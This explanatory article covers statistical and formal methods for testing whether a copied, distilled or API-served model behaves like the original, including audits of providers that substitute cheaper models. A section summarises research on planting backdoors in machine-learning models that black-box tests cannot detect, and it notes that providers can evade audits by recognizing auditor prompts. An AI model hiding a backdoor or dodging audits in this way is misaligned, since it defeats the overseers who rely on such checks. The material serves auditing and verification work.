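Programmers call step 2 differential testing. Nobody has to know the right answer for any input, so a program can try millions of inputs unattended. This suits copies because a copy should reproduce the original's wrong answers too.

You can also compare values inside the two systems, as AprVisual's developer does wire by wire. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TTrace, a tool for models spread over many machines. It compares a model's intermediate values with those of a trusted reference and is meant to distinguish bugs from ordinary rounding.

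Typical inputs often miss differences, partly because the builder has usually fixed the ones they reveal. Suppose a copied processor compares two 32-bit numbers correctly unless they are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million random pairs have about a 0.02 percent chance of revealing the error. A tester who tries two equal numbers finds it immediately. Other good test inputs are zero, the largest possible number, an empty message and, for a neural network, inputs on which its two leading answers are almost tied.

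Measuring how often a copy fails in ordinary use requires a random sample of the inputs that users actually send. Hand-picked inputs can't establish that rate, because a copy that fails on 30 of 100 inputs chosen to be difficult could still fail on only one in a thousand everyday inputs, or one in a billion.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose you draw 3,000 such inputs at random and the copy matches on every one. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so you can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

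That may not be good enough. A service with a million requests a day and a failure rate of 0.1 percent fails a thousand times a day. Rare differences are also very likely to escape such a test:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that the test would hit a one-in-a-million difference |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
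| 300,000 | 0.001% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts are 30 questions, each worded a hundred ways, and the wording hardly matters, the prompts count as about 30 trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

The test inputs also have to resemble the inputs in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. If snow appears in one test drive in 10,000, a thousand test drives will include no snow about 90 percent of the time. Srivastava proves that in such a case no way of analyzing the test results can guarantee an average error below 0.23 in the estimated risk, on a scale from 0 to 1.

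Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results. If the inputs that expose a difference are scattered at random and make up a share ε of all inputs, the probability that m tries hit one is at most m·ε, however cleverly the tester chooses. Deliberate search works so well in practice because real differences tend to lie at boundaries, in rare instructions and in other places that an experienced tester can guess.

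### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Companies often claim that two systems behave the same because they found no statistically significant difference between them. This usually means that the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were identical, was above 5 percent. A small test is very likely to give that result even if the systems differ.

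An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. You first state a margin, the largest difference that you would accept. You then assume that the true difference is at least that large and claim equivalence only if the data rule this out. In practice, you calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90 percent and not 95 because the method runs a separate 5 percent test at each end.)

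Here are two invented tests of whether a copy refuses harmful requests as often as the original. Both use a margin of 3 percentage points and a separate random sample of requests for each model.

| Requests per model | Original refuses | Copy refuses | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the drop | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | No (p = 0.16) | −2 to 22 points | Not shown |
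| 20,000 | 90% | 89% | Yes (p = 0.001) | 0.5 to 1.5 points | Yes |

The difference in the small test is not significant, although the copy may refuse 22 percentage points less often. The difference in the large test is significant but too small to matter by the stated margin.

The margin, meaning the largest difference that still counts as the same behavior, has to be based on something other than the statistical test, such as how serious a failure would be or how much the original varies between runs. Two systems can have the same average score and still answer individual questions differently, so a claim about individual answers needs a margin on the disagreement rate.

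### Is this the model you paid for?

Someone who uses a language model through a company's service sees only the text it returns. In 2024, outside auditors mostly checked such services by their scores on short-answer benchmarks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed that auditors instead collect replies from both the service and the published weights, then test whether the two samples could come from the same model.

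Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, starts from a measure of how similar two replies are. They count the positions at which the replies have the same character, and then calculate

MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two service replies) − 2 · (average similarity of one of each)

Suppose the reference model always answers a prompt with "cat", while the service answers "cat" half the time and "cot" the other half. Two reference replies match in 3 letter positions. Two service replies match in 2.5 on average, as do a reference reply and a service reply. The MMD is 3 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and it would be 0 if the models were identical.

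Even two samples from the same system usually differ, so the auditor also needs to know how large the number gets by chance. One way to find out is to pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the number, repeating this many times. If the original value is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor reports a difference.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered, for example by rounding the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

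They then tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. They accepted a service if it matched the weights at either 32 or 16 bits. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Some were further from the published weights than a different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, as did those of Azure and Deepinfra. The paper discloses the connection, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

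The other 20 services passed a test for differences, which doesn't show that they were equivalent to the published weights. An equivalence test would require the estimated MMD, including its uncertainty, to be below a stated margin. That still wouldn't be quite enough, because this MMD can be zero for models that never give the same answer. Suppose one model says "bat" or "cot" with equal probability and the other says "bot" or "cat". Each position has the same mix of letters in both models, so the average similarity is 2 within each model and between them, and the MMD is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The total variation distance between the two models is 1, the largest possible.

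### Audits in 2025 and 2026

*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues proposed the same year. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them by its probability under the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end suggests that the service is running a different model.

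Later audits deal with two complications. Honest providers run the same weights with different temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, so an auditor who compares them all with one reference may wrongly accuse one of them. A dishonest provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) handles both by looking at individual replies. It scores each reply by how improbable it is under the claimed model, in standard deviations above what is usual for that model's own replies. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch's scores center on zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate differences in settings, and counts the replies that still score above 3. If scores followed a normal distribution, a batch of 200 from the claimed model would contain 0.27 such replies on average. The actual threshold comes from running the claimed model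 under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

On 26 honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution in 13 of 16 test settings. With 200 requests for short replies, the MMD and rank-based tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, had no chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution, so passing either test would have shown nothing about substitution on that scale.

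API-TAIL can miss substitutions too. It never detected a 10 percent substitution in ordinary user traffic, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

Other 2026 methods rely on specially designed prompts:

- *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of what each model knows as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen clean comparisons still leave a false-alarm rate of up to 17 percent, by the calculation above.
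- *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which asks for random output and estimates what share of requests goes to another model. A small pilot predicts how many requests the audit will need.
- *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits relays, companies that pass requests on to someone else's model. It calculates a p-value for each prompt and combines them with a formula that gives small values a lot of weight. If nine prompts give 0.5 and a tenth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.01.

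A provider that recognizes an auditor's prompts can use the right model for only those prompts. This is harder if the prompts look like ordinary requests and the auditor can easily replace them.

### A difference that no efficient test can find

An auditor who sends enough requests will eventually find a difference that appears in one request in a million. But a dishonest builder can plant a difference that no practical number of requests will find, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

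In one example, a bank pays a supplier to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The supplier returns a model with a backdoor, which lets anyone who has a secret key alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, every training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that black-box tests can't detect. Without the key, no efficient program that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one, except with a negligible chance of success. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Seeing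 some altered applications also doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one.

This theorem doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the weights. Under stronger assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version for certain simple networks with one hidden layer in which even the weights and the training data don't help the tester. They don't prove this for large language models.

The theorem concerns a builder who deliberately hides a difference. Rounding errors and gaps in training aren't designed to escape detection, so testing for them is still worthwhile, though accidental differences can also appear in unexpected places. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model picks up a liking for cats from lists of numbers, and a test made up of number lists would miss it. Someone who has only a black-box test and doesn't trust the builder can't justify claiming that two models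 behave the same on every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest weakening backdoors without finding them, for example by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if you know roughly how much the builder alters inputs to trigger the backdoor. Too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### Proving that two systems are equal

Chip designers can often prove that two circuits behave the same instead of only testing them. They feed both circuits the same inputs and add a small circuit that outputs 1 if any of the results differ. A program called a solver then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that there is none, the two circuits give the same outputs for every input.

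A solver can prove that two adders behave the same without trying every input. Two 64-bit numbers can be combined in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10²² years. The solver can instead show that if the adders agree on the carry into one digit, they also agree on that digit and on the next carry. Applying this from the first digit to the last covers all the combinations. For circuits with memory, designers pair up the registers and prove that matching contents always lead to matching contents at the next tick. Such a pairing is called a bisimulation.

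Proving that two neural networks behave the same is harder, mostly because of the function max(0, x). Each unit that uses it is either off or on, so a network of 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider. The two networks also seldom match exactly, so the proof has to show that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other.

Many verifiers therefore calculate limits on each unit's output instead of following every combination. Doing this separately for the two networks loses a lot of precision. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, has an output between 0 and 1. An identical copy has the same limits, so they show only that the two outputs differ by at most 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains a method that follows the difference itself through both networks. For identical units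 with identical inputs, that difference is exactly 0. If rounding has changed the copy's first weight from 1 to 1.01, the weighted sums differ by at most 0.01. The function max(0, x) can't increase a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

The limits still get looser with every layer. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), programs that check the actual computer arithmetic did best on separate parts of a network, and their success rate dropped below 10% on whole networks. *SimCert* (2026) instead aims to certify that a compressed network probably behaves like the original.

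For large language models, proofs of equivalence are more realistic when both systems use the same weights and only the software differs. A checker can then try to turn one program's calculation into the other's using rules such as a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* takes roughly this approach to versions of a model written in different programming frameworks. These rules hold for exact numbers, but the programs round their numbers, so they can still write different text. The rules don't help with a distilled student, because its weights differ from the teacher's.

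### From the same outputs to the same insides

Even two systems with provably identical outputs can work differently, like the two programs that added three numbers in different orders. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an extreme hypothetical case. A team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and a machine stores the list. Each time you type a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types out its next line.

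The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. But he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but had quite different mental processes.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's own rough figures, an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, so the list would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block replies that he is refuting a definition of intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) calculates from the laws of physics that a machine relying on memorized answers could not pass a test longer than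 a few seconds. Even if Block is right about the definition, a long conversation is still strong evidence that a real machine isn't just looking up answers.

Another reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts Block's example but holds that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that one could also credit the machine with some intelligence, since it does process information.

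Functionalists can agree with Block about the lookup table. In their view, a state is a belief or a pain because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other internal states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004)). The table has the right inputs and outputs, but it lacks internal states that relate to one another as a person's beliefs and desires do. A copy that preserves those relations would have the same mental states as the original, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a functionalist would attribute those states to an emulation at the right level of detail but not necessarily to a simulation.

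Block doubts this too. He thinks a computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body, and so behaved exactly as you would, arguably wouldn't be intelligent. It would be calculating particle paths to mimic your thinking. A functionalist could answer that the calculation contains all the relations between your mental states. Testing outputs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about the outputs.

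Memorization is also a problem on a smaller scale. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating Block's lookup machine as the default explanation for a language model's success until evidence refutes it. They conclude that the models do more than look things up, but a model whose training data included the test questions may be repeating the answers. A student that has seen its teacher's answers to the test prompts will also agree with the teacher more often on those prompts than on new ones. Testing on new prompts fixes that problem, but a claim that two systems work the same way internally needs evidence from inside them, such as the results of swapping internal values between runs.

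### Two ways to word the same claim

Suppose a gas company has distilled a large model into a small one that sorts customers' emails. All the details here are invented. A weak claim would be:

> The distilled model is equivalent to the original. We found no significant difference in accuracy.

This doesn't say which emails the company used, how many there were or how large a difference would have counted, and it covers accuracy but not agreement. A sound claim for the same model would be:

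> We compared student version 2 with teacher version 5 on sorting English emails into 12 categories. Before testing, we decided to call them equivalent for this task if they chose different categories for fewer than 3 percent of emails. We drew 3,000 emails at random from those customers sent in September, after training had ended. The models disagreed on 60 (2.0 percent). With 95 percent confidence, the disagreement rate on such emails is below 2.5 percent. When we ran the teacher twice, its answers differed on 9 of the 3,000. We also wrote 400 emails to provoke disagreements and found 52. The most serious involved gas leaks described without the word "gas". The teacher marked all 25 of these emails as urgent and the student only 17, so the student is not a safe replacement for detecting leaks. We did not test other languages or emails designed to trick the models. Our claim covers which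 category each model chooses, not how it chooses, and it does not apply if anyone retrains the student.
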